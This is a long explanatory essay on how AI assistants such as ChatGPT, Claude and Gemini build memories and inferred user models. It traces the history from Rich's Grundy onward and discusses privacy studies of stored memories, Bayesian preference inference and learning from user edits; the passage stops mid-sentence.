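# How AI assistants use memory and learned user models in place of explicit instructions

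## What memory adds to a short request

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models to answer requests in ordinary language, and increasingly they also carry out tasks such as searching, sending mail and making reservations. In their first years, they started every conversation afresh. Since 2024, their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have added memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps and uses across conversations. The companies present memory mostly as a way to save users from repeating themselves, but it also means that an assistant acts on what it has stored about the user as well as on the words of the request.

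The request "book dinner for Friday" specifies the meal and the day. It leaves open the place, the price, the time, who is coming, what they can eat and, strictly speaking, whether the user wants a table or a delivery. Some of these gaps matter more than others. A restaurant that is a little loud would make the evening slightly worse, but a kitchen that cannot keep gluten off the plate could make a guest ill. From these four words, the assistant has to infer the user's intent, which is what they actually want, whether or not they said it.

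### Where the missing details come from

The first source of guidance is the explicit instruction, which is what the user says in the current request that they want done. A detailed one ("somewhere quiet and vegetarian near the office, four of us, seven o'clock") would leave the assistant little to fill in. The next source is custom instructions, which the user writes once and the assistant receives with every conversation. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters of them on the free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a comparison of five assistants' help pages. "I am vegetarian" fits easily within those limits, but there is little room to describe a person's whole taste in restaurants.

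Memory can hold much more than a short request states. In one example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its newest memory system, a user who once wrote "I'm vegetarian" should get vegetarian suggestions when they later ask about meal prep. In another, a user asks for take-out "tonight that's still open" without saying where they are. An assistant with a stale memory of a trip offers all-night places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, while one with an updated memory looks near the user's home in California. These are the company's illustrations, not test results, but they show how an answer based on outdated memory can read as confidently as one based on current memory.

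When none of this helps, the assistant relies on general assumptions about people: dinner is at about seven, the diner wants a mid-priced restaurant nearby, and no one in the group avoids any foods.

Diet is the detail that memory is most likely to lack, and the only one missing from the dinner request where a wrong guess can hurt somebody. By default, Claude does not store subjects such as health or religious belief. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude will remember once the user switches on a setting, and a kosher or halal diet would presumably fall under the same default. OpenAI likewise said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked, and Fortune reports that Google trained Gemini to avoid proactive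 assumptions about health. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, but if memory contains nothing about diet and the assistant doesn't ask, it will assume that everyone eats everything.

### What the user said and what the system concluded

Suppose the assistant has stored the note "prefers quiet restaurants". The user may have typed those words and asked the assistant to remember them. A program may have written the note as a summary of several conversations in which the user complained about noise. Or the system may have inferred it because the user kept picking the quieter place from a list, without ever mentioning noise. The note would read the same in all three cases, although the user wrote it only in the first.

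A user model is any representation of a user's traits, preferences or goals from which a system predicts what the user wants. The preference profile is the part of the model that records what the user likes, avoids or requires. An inferred preference is one that the system concludes from the user's behaviour or remarks and that the user never stated directly. A saved memory is a single stored statement about the user, which the system writes either at the user's request or on its own. A synthesised memory is a profile that a background process builds from many past conversations and keeps updating. Either type can contain stated or inferred information, so a saved memory may hold a guess and a synthesised one may preserve the user's exact words.

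The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls a preference explicit if the user states it directly, and implicit if the agent has to infer it from behaviour or context. It adds that explicit preferences are informative but sparse, which is why builders rely on implicit ones. The distinction is less clear in practice. OpenAI lists "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, because the user states a fact and the system infers the wish for local options.

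One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how hard it can be to tell what a user said from what the system inferred. A user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT already has the user's preferences from past travel planning, including wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and a quiet dinner over a crowded bar. It advises against hawker centres, the city's open food halls, on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have said exactly that, or the system may have inferred it from the preference for a quiet dinner, but the answer would be worded the same way in either case.

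Xu and colleagues also put the matter formally. Write $s$ for the situation, including the request, $h$ for the agent's working state and $a$ for its next action. An agent without a user model chooses by a policy $\pi(a \mid s, h)$. A personalised agent chooses by

$$\pi(a \mid s, h, \hat{p}_u), \qquad \hat{p}_u = p(D_u),$$

where $D_u$ is the data it has collected about user $u$ and $\hat{p}_u$ is the estimate of that user's preferences which it computes from the data. The same request can then lead to different outcomes for different people, which is the purpose. The ideal policy is the one with the highest expected value of $R_u$, the user's own satisfaction with how things went. So the agent acts on an estimate, and the user judges the result by what they really wanted. The data in $D_u$ come partly from before the task and partly from the task itself, and in the survey's account it is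 the current interaction that reflects what the user wants at the moment. A long record of quiet dinners is good evidence about the person and weaker evidence about this Friday.

### Grundy, a program that played librarian

Systems that model their users are much older than language models. The 1988 *Preface* to a volume on user modelling dates the start of the field to either 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on dialogue systems that reason about a speaker's intentions, or 1979, when Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels based on its users' personality traits. Present-day assistants both interpret the request and model the person making it.

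*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) starts from the example of a librarian whom a stranger asks for books on China. The right answer depends on whether the stranger is a child, a tourist or a scholar, which the librarian works out from a quick impression, some assumptions and a few questions. Rich's system, Grundy, imitated this with stereotypes, or clusters of traits that tend to go together. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few single words. Particular words triggered particular stereotypes, and each stereotype predicted traits with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Every user also started with a stereotype named ANY-PERSON, which supplied middle-of-the-road values at very low confidence so that anything more specific would override them. These values are an early and unusually explicit version of the general assumptions in the dinner example.

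Rich prints a session between the program Grundy and a user named John Greene. From the name "John", Grundy activated its MAN stereotype and recorded a taste for suspense and a dislike of romance. John described himself as, among other things, "jewish". From that word alone, Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in God, and it recommended a novel about a girl who goes through Catholic schools and nearly becomes a nun. When John said no, Grundy went through its reasons one at a time, starting with the least certain, until he rejected the religious theme. It then corrected its record of him. Rich thought the inference reasonable because people who mention a religious group often care about religious ideas, but granted that the word may refer to an ethnic group instead.

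Rich gives two reasons for inferring facts about users instead of asking for them. Answering enough questions to build a full model would annoy people, and people are unreliable about themselves, a claim she supports with psychological experiments on the limits of introspection. The second reason has wider consequences, because it allows a system to prefer its own conclusion to the user's account. Grundy did not go that far. It stored the justification for each belief with the belief, and it looked for facts first in the current dialogue, then in the file on the user, then in general knowledge, so what John said today overrode what was in his file. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT may add relevant details from past conversations to a new one. The stored details and the request can therefore reach the model together, and there need not be a fixed order like Grundy's for choosing between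 them.

Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They judged 102 suggestions good and 39 bad when it used the user model, a success rate of 72%, compared with 54 good and 60 bad, or 47%, when it picked books at random. Some of the gain may come from how Grundy described the books, because it also used the model to decide which features to mention and chose those at random in the random condition. A suggestion counted as good if the user said they might like the book, before reading it. Rich reports that Grundy inferred an interest in the conflict between art and science for ten users and was right about nine. The tenth had no such interest, despite fitting three stereotypes that predicted it.

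### Maes and Shneiderman

By the 1990s the argument had moved to whether software should act on such models. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated this at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and take the initiative on the user's behalf. She said people had too much to keep track of and therefore had to delegate. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it.

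Shneiderman wanted users to see their options on the screen and act on them directly, with results they could predict. In a press release, ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences, summed up the objection to agents as a claim that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman himself put most weight on responsibility, arguing that users can answer for a decision only if they understood what the system was going to do. He gave the example of a colleague who had photographed the debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. The camera focuses on whatever is in the centre of the frame, and it had focused on the background poster.

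In this debate, "agent" referred to two rather different kinds of software. Letizia, from Maes's laboratory, tracked a user's web browsing, extracted keywords from the pages visited and pointed out links the user might like. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods on terms the user set, such as asking $12 for a CD, accepting no less than $9 and taking up to two months to sell it. Both acted for the user, but only Letizia had to infer what the user wanted. Much of Shneiderman's worry about predictability applies far more strongly to Letizia than to Kasbah.

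Maes and Shneiderman ended closer than they began. Maes held that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive methods "below the table", provided that users could still predict what the system would do. He praised a principle from Maes's own writing, "Make the user model available to the user", but complained that few agent builders followed it. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes conceded that she worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Assistants have since moved beyond such problems. Fortune notes that Microsoft's Copilot can make reservations for its users, and McNeal (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* that Claude gained the ability to send email through Gmail in August 2026.

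### From saved memories to synthesised profiles

OpenAI tested memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and launched it that April as saved memories. In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on users' past chats. Claude gained the ability to search past chats in August 2025 and memory for business customers in September, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Memory reached individual subscribers on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025). In January 2026 Google released Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's mail, photos and search history for context. On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out its current synthesised memory, a stronger version of a background process it had introduced the year before (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially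 if you're on the free tier*). On 25 August Anthropic gave Claude's chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, a shared memory that Claude updates during the conversation.

Over these two and a half years, the profile has come to depend less on the user deciding to write it. Even in the 2024 test, OpenAI told users that they could already either ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself". But OpenAI now describes the old system's reliance on cues such as "remember" as a weakness, and ChatGPT's ability to remember what comes up naturally in conversation as an improvement.

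There is a decent case that such a profile preserves what the user has said rather than replacing it. People leave out what they expect a listener to take for granted, a point that Rich borrowed from research on how programs understand stories. A user who told the assistant in March that they are vegetarian, and who doesn't mention it when asking for dinner in October, is probably relying on the assistant to remember, so booking a steakhouse would disregard what they said.

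The case for treating a remembered note as part of the request is weaker when the user contributed less to the note. A summary is based on something the user said, but a program chose the wording and decided what to drop. A preference inferred from behaviour, which the user never stated, is only a guess at what they would have said. Even an accurate note can mislead. A user who likes quiet dinners may be planning a birthday for ten this Friday, and their not mentioning noise in the request is poor evidence that they want somewhere quiet.

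## How memories are written, and who decides what is kept

When a user says something in a chat, the system decides whether to keep it. If so, a model rewords the remark as a statement about the user, and the system stores it. In a later conversation, software adds the statement to the text that the model receives, so it can affect the answer. Users can also decide what is kept by asking the assistant to remember something, but they seldom do.

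### From a remark to a stored note

These steps are easiest to follow in ChatGPT's saved memories, because European data protection law (the GDPR) lets users obtain a copy of their own records. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 80 people who donated their copies. In an example they give from the ChatGPT app, a user types "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves it as a memory without being asked.

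The model that writes ChatGPT's replies uses a tool named bio to add, change and delete saved memories. To save something the user has said, the model sends bio a sentence. OpenAI instructs the model to keep what will help in later conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks, and to leave out trivia, short-lived facts and sensitive data unless the user asks it to save them.

A memory is usually a sentence about "the user" in the third person. When one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", the memory became "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but it records a single request as a lasting taste. Someone making a playlist for a friend's party could have typed the same words.

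OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the conversations they came from, so deleting a chat does not delete a memory made from it. The memory can then remain after the only evidence of how it arose is gone. A system can also store some of that evidence. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for fewer transfers on a trip to Tokyo. The agent writes "prefer trains; fewer transfers" to its database and also logs that the traveller accepted the itinerary. Anyone who doubts the preference can check the logged event, much as Grundy could look up its reasons.

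The model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a stored note has an effect only when the product adds it to the prompt alongside the new request. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when doing so is likely to improve the answer, and that it may include remembered details in a web search, such as the user's diet when they want a restaurant. The system therefore chooses for the user both what to store and, later, what to add to the prompt.

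### Lists and "dreaming"

OpenAI's first memory system wrote notes one at a time during the conversation. OpenAI now compares it to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also weren't updated as time passed. If a user said in May that they were going to Singapore in July, the list would still show the trip as upcoming in September.

The process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" writes a synthesised memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes this memory as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of the old system's bulleted list.

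Dreaming also revises facts as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This keeps the memory up to date, but it replaces what the user said with an inference. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the new memory is false. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google report on how Gemini uses personal data, reports that Gemini makes a similar error, often treating a record of a transaction as a completed action. For example, it may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.

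A list of memories is easier to check than a synthesised profile, because each entry is a separate claim that stays the same until someone changes it. A profile can change without the user doing anything, as ChatGPT reassesses what is most useful to remember, so one that is accurate now may not be accurate next month. Besides chats, OpenAI lists saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for the profile. It may therefore draw on both the user's own standing guidance and an email that somebody else wrote.

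### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI compared three versions of ChatGPT's memory: saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025), and the current system (2026). They scored 41.5%, 67.9% and 82.8% on a test of factual recall. The score on a test of following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The Decoder gives an earlier preference score of 31.4%, presumably from 2024. The score on questions whose right answer changes over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

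OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and they measure recall and compliance. The recall test uses prompts that the model cannot answer well without a fact about the user. For example, someone who has discussed their camera with ChatGPT asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and the model gets credit if it uses the right details. The preference test covers cases like the vegetarian who asks about meal prep.

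The 2026 system recalled about twice as many facts as the 2024 list did, which is evidence against the worry that synthesis would lose facts through constant rewriting. However, the new system still fell short on more than a quarter of the preference test, so users with important constraints, such as a vegetarian diet, probably still need to check its suggestions.

In each of OpenAI's examples, the remembered detail is relevant to the answer, so a system could do very well on such tests and still mention the user's camera in conversations unrelated to photography. The tests also don't measure whether the user would have wanted ChatGPT to keep the fact. Judging that requires looking at what the system stores.

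### How Claude and Gemini write memories

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude used to keep a summary of the user's chats, which it updated every 24 hours and supplied to each new conversation outside a project. Some Enterprise customers still have this version. Claude now saves memories during the chat, in short files that each cover one topic. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September. Claude saves the change without being told to, and the next conversation starts with the new date.

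Both companies present their redesign as a way of keeping memory current. OpenAI's list went out of date because nothing revised the entries, whereas Anthropic's daily summary could be up to a day behind. Anthropic's new design also has a drawback, described in its *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Under the old system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the synthesis. Now the memories made from it stay until the user deletes them one by one or resets the whole memory.

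The older version of Claude's memory focused on work, while the current one also covers the people and places in a user's life. Claude normally decides what to save, although users can tell it to remember something. The main exception is sensitive topics, which Claude leaves out by default. The first time it declines to save one, it shows a notice with the option to switch them on. Even with these topics switched on, Anthropic says Claude will refuse requests to store some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status.

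Gemini separates users' own statements from its conclusions more clearly than the other two. One feature stores only what users type into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". A separate feature uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights". When Google introduced the past-chats setting in Canada, it said the setting was on by default.

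Gemini's privacy notice warns that it may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. Where this personalisation is on by default, an illness that a user mentions in passing could affect later answers, while Claude's default settings should keep it out of memory.

Gemini can also gather information about the user when it receives a request, through Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that connects it to Google's other apps. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but Venkatachary writes that a person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which finds the relevant pieces and condenses them to fit within the model's limit. If the user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini looks for the hotel booking in recent emails and for past restaurant reservations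 that suggest what the user likes.

In such a case, the evidence may be a receipt rather than anything the user said, and receipts are easy to misread. In one of Google's examples, a user buys heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother, and Gemini then suggests heavy metal concerts to the user.

### What 80 people's memories contained

The company pages describe how memory should work, but they don't include counts of what it has stored about real people. The study by Dash and colleagues is valuable because it provides them. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third of the participants were in the United States and most of the others were in Europe. Sixty-five had saved memories, 2,050 in total. The conversations that produced these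 memories contained 22,971 user messages, or about eleven per memory.

Users had asked for only 84 of the memories (4%), and ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of saved memories as dependent on strong cues such as "remember".

The 4% comes from a search for keywords such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" in the message that triggered each memory. This search would miss a request like "from now on, keep it short". The paper lists only English search terms, although 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed more requests. It could also wrongly count "note that the meeting is on Tuesday" as a request to store something. But even if the true share were three times as high, ChatGPT would still have initiated seven in eight memories.

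The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the memories. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them, and data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion, in 7%. About a third of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's rules require a request from the user before such details are stored. But the 7% amounts to more than 140 memories, and the keyword search found only 84 requests of any kind, so requests cannot explain them all. These labels are rough. On a sample of 100 memories, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

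GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories, and here it agreed with the annotators far more often (93%). The figure is less intrusive than it sounds, because the categories come from research on how people understand each other's minds, and the most common by far, at 73% of the psychological memories, is "desires", which includes preferences and goals. A note that someone likes short answers would presumably count, and the memory feature is meant to keep such notes. Emotions appear in 14% of the psychological memories. One records that the user has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a named user is afraid of failure, particularly in career decisions.

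The abstract also reports that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". The number comes from a simple measure of shared words. For a memory $m$ and a body of text $c$, it is

$$\text{match}(m, c) = \frac{\text{number of words in } m \text{ that also appear in } c}{\text{number of words in } m}.$$

On average, 47% of a memory's words appeared in the message that triggered it, and 63% appeared somewhere in the user's side of the conversation. The figure reaches 84% only when the words are compared with the user's full history, including earlier memories. This comparison is lenient because a word counts wherever it appears in that history. For example, only "Nirvana" from the memory "User likes Nirvana" appears in the request for similar bands. But "likes" will probably appear somewhere in months of chats, and "user" appears in many of ChatGPT's own notes, so the memory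 could score 100% even if the person had never mentioned liking the band.

In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. It judged 77% to be stated outright or paraphrased, 14% to be logical inferences, 5% to be weakly supported and 4% to be unsupported. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings are too low because the information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not see. Most of the memories therefore reflect what people wrote, but up to 23%, or about 470, go beyond it.

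These figures describe the older list of saved memories, since Dash and colleagues published in February 2026, before OpenAI released its current system. That system's continually rewritten profile has no fixed entries to count in the same way. The share of memories that users request has probably not risen, though, because dreaming is meant to make requests unnecessary.

### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues also propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would work before ChatGPT saves a memory. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, alerts the user if that could be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

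The researchers built it from open models that anyone can run, using examples from five of the participants. Some versions learned from a few examples in the prompt, and others received further training. These versions imitated ChatGPT's memory-writing fairly well. When the researchers had them write a memory for every message, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, the share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. ChatGPT's selectiveness therefore gives users some protection, but not much.

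They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new version revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for the trained models and 100% for the prompted ones. Two of the researchers judged that the answers remained as useful in 87% and 91% of cases. These results are promising, but the test compared two wordings of each message and did not show what ChatGPT's memory would have saved from the new one.

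To keep a fact out of memory with this tool, users also have to stop speaking as themselves. The question about cannabis strategies could come from a student writing an essay, and an assistant that reads it that way will give a drier answer than a person trying to quit may need. A setting that let users speak plainly without the remark being remembered would avoid this problem. Temporary chats, which all three companies offer in some form, come close.

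### Accurate notes that the user would not have written

An accurate memory may still be one that the user would not have chosen to keep. One participant, apparently working on a model of a political system, told ChatGPT that they had "already reverted the senate's ability to dissolve the house". ChatGPT saved this almost word for word, and the judge gave it the top rating, "directly stated", though it described only a passing step in the project. Another memory records that the user did not know what a Gantt chart was and has now learned that it is a project management tool, which few people would include in a description of themselves.

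The notes an assistant keeps can mislead even when each one is accurate. People often ask an assistant for help with a problem but rarely report back when it goes away. If someone asks for help during a lonely month, the assistant may save a note about loneliness and never hear about the better months that follow. Dreaming can put a note about a trip into the past tense once the trip's date has passed, but a note about loneliness has no known end date to show when it needs updating.

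Rewording a remark as a memory also tends to remove its audience and purpose. One memory in the study records that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A person might well explain this once to get a fuller answer to a medical question. There is no sign that the user chose to have it kept as background for every future conversation, including those about holidays or cover letters.

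The same thing can happen with more ordinary notes. Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Saturday's place was so loud that my mother couldn't hear a word." The note "prefers quiet restaurants" would be a fair summary, and a judge checking it against the conversation would probably approve it. The user might instead have written "somewhere quiet when Mum is coming". Only the assistant's version would rule out noisy places for a Friday dinner with friends.

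## How preferences are inferred from what users do

Most of the notes described so far began with something the user typed. An assistant can also learn from what the user does: which restaurant they pick from a list, how they rewrite a draft, what they buy, where they take photos and what is on their screen. The user doesn't state a preference in any of these cases, so the system has to infer one that would explain the behavior.

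### Working backwards from a choice

The standard way to reason here is Bayes' rule. Write $\theta$ for a possible preference and $b$ for the behaviour the system has observed. Then

$$P(\theta \mid b) \propto P(b \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The prior, $P(\theta)$, is how probable the preference was before the system observed the behaviour, and it often reflects how common the preference is among people. The likelihood, $P(b \mid \theta)$, is how probable the behaviour would be if the user had that preference. The updated probability of each possible preference is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the preferences add up to one.

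The likelihood depends on how people choose. A common model assumes that they usually pick what they like best but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta u_\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u_\theta(a')}}.$$

Here $u_\theta(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to a user with preference $\theta$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the user chooses higher-value options. At $\beta = 0$ the user chooses at random, and at high $\beta$ they almost always choose the best option.

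Suppose that 30% of users prefer quiet restaurants and pick the quieter of two places 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it half the time. One quiet choice raises the probability that a user prefers quiet from 30% to 41%, and five in a row raise it to 82%. A note saying "prefers quiet restaurants" would therefore be premature after one dinner and reasonable, though possibly wrong, after five. An assistant built on a language model usually reads the record and writes a conclusion without doing this calculation, but the calculation shows how much confidence the record could justify.

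### Hundreds of photos at a golf course

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes using the feature to buy tyres for the family minivan. Gemini found the licence plate number in a photo. It also suggested all-weather tyres, among other options, and referred to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in the photos. Unlike the plate number, which anyone can check against the picture, the tyre suggestion depends on a guess about how the family drives.

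Woodward, a Google vice-president, also explains how such guesses go wrong. Hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when in fact they love their son and go for his sake. Some invented numbers show why the photos cannot settle the matter:

| Explanation | Probability before the photos | Chance of hundreds of golf photos | Probability after the photos |
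|---|---|---|---|
| Loves golf | 10% | 20% | 83% |
| Goes for a son who plays | 2% | 20% | 17% |
| Neither | 88% | 0.01% | under 1% |

The photos all but eliminate the third explanation, but they leave the odds between the other two at five to one in favor of "loves golf". Another thousand photos wouldn't change those odds, because each is as likely to come from a devoted parent as from a keen golfer. "Loves golf" is more likely only because of the assumption that golf lovers outnumber golf parents, yet a note in the user's profile would read like something the system had learned about this person.

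A system can easily end up more confident than 83%. If it never considers the son, the same numbers make it 99.6% sure that the user loves golf. If it wrongly assumes that each photo is 1% more likely to come from a golf lover, the error multiplies the odds by about 20 over 300 photos and raises the probability from 83% to 99%.

Other evidence could separate the two explanations, such as an album in which the son holds the club in every picture and the user never does. If nine in ten parents who go for their child's sake would have an album like that, but only one in ten golf lovers would, the probability that the user loves golf drops to about 36%. Google's remedy is for the user to tell Gemini "I don't like golf". That corrects the inferred preference but doesn't explain the visits, and an assistant that then avoided golf altogether might fail to suggest a good weekend outing for the user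 and son.

Some evidence suggests that models handle this kind of case poorly. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models on conversations with 1,000 simulated users, most of whom revealed their preferences only indirectly. The models were right about users' own preferences 42% of the time, but only 17.5% when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's. They also did better on preferences that fit a stereotype of the user (49%) than on ones that went against it (33%), which is consistent with relying too heavily on priors about people in general.

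### What people choose and what they want

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, so a long enough record should average them out. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that some mistakes go the same way every time. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host assumes that people's choices show what they want (an assumption called revealed preference), concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. But the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Seeing the guest do the same at more parties would make the host more certain of this conclusion, even if it is wrong.

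One model divides the user of an online feed into an impulsive part and a deliberate part. With probability $p$, the current item appeals to the impulsive part, and the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the deliberate part decides whether to stay on the feed. In this model, the user's real preferences are those of the deliberate part.

Suppose the deliberate part wants ten items on average, each worth 1.5 to it, and the time spent on each item is worth 1. Those ten items leave the user better off by 5. But once the deliberate part has had enough, the impulsive part keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. If $p$ is 0.9, the user sees nine unwanted items, loses time worth 9, and ends the visit worse off by 4. The platform's log shows 19 items instead of ten, so the user appears to be enjoying the feed more. A user who foresees this will not open the app,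 which is how the model accounts for heavy users who suddenly quit.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so a profit motive does not cause the error. An assistant designed to help its user could make the same mistake with a record of late-night burger orders. Kleinberg and colleagues still see some use in behaviour as evidence, since a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. But guests eat the same way from a bowl they would rather not have refilled.

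What people say they want can differ from what they choose. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people descriptions of emails in pairs and asked which email they would rather have AI help them draft. Their choices favoured emails that took effort to write, and urgency had no overall effect. Yet when the participants ranked four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average. A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on behaviour and 58.9% for one that weighted all four equally.

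This is modest support for Rich's claim that people are unreliable sources of information about themselves. The behavioural rule did better by less than four points, and effort's average rank (2.18) was close to urgency's (2.06). The behaviour also consisted of choices between written scenarios, so nobody faced a real deadline.

Lai and colleagues treat people's choices as correct and judge their explanations against them, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues hold that the choices themselves can be mistaken. I think neither result gives an assistant much reason to doubt an ordinary instruction. Working out what drove fifteen choices is hard, but people can say "I'm vegetarian" or "somewhere quiet tonight" without any special insight into their own minds.

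### Learning from edits to a draft

An edit is more informative than a click, because it shows what the user rejected and what they put in its place. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a method called CIPHER that turns edits into written preferences:

1. The user provides a task, such as a document to summarise.
2. CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks, along with the preference it recorded for each, and a language model merges these into one description.
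3. The model writes a draft that follows the description.
4. The user edits the draft. The cost of the round is the number of tokens they insert, delete or replace.
5. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the model writes down a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points". Otherwise CIPHER records the description it has just used.

Because the method looks up similar tasks, it can learn that someone writes informally to family and formally to colleagues. The preferences are also written in plain language, so users could read and correct them. That would be harder if a developer instead trained the model on the edits, an approach that *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies.

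CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of several alternatives over 200 rounds each of summaries and emails. However, the user was GPT-4, following preferences the researchers had written in advance. It checked every draft against those preferences and edited the ones that fell short, which real users do less diligently.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried simpler versions of the idea on 30 people, who edited ten summaries for either children or busy managers. Showing the model a person's previous edits did not measurably bring its drafts closer to the versions they wanted. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did, but all eight people in that group seemed to be only cutting sentences, and there were signs of fatigue. The list could also be too vague to use. One entry, that the user had shortened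 the summary significantly, was correct but included no lengths, and later summaries did not get shorter.

A more basic weakness of step 5 is that it treats a barely edited draft as confirmation that the system was right, when people often settle for a draft that is good enough. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes experiments in which writers edited an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and the edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. Users are likely to leave a draft alone whether they love it or can't be bothered to fix it, so doing so is weak evidence of either. The edits people do make are not always reliable either. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinical documentation, cautions against treating every clinician's edit as correct.

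### A user model built from email and screenshots

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can learn from anything on a user's screen. The system stores plain-language statements about the user, each with a confidence score, the evidence behind it and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.

When a new observation arrives, a model explains what it might mean, then writes a statement about the user and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The system looks up related statements and revises them if necessary. In one example, it had recorded with confidence 6 that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then recorded, also with confidence 6, that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and combined the two statements into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with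 confidence 10.

This process has been loosely compared to Bayesian updating, but the model generates the score without having to compare different explanations for what the user did. For example, someone planning a dessert for an office party might have done the same things.

Even so, the system did fairly well with real people. Eighteen participants let it process their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including every statement with the highest confidence. The researchers also measured how well the confidence scores matched the verdicts, using the Brier score:

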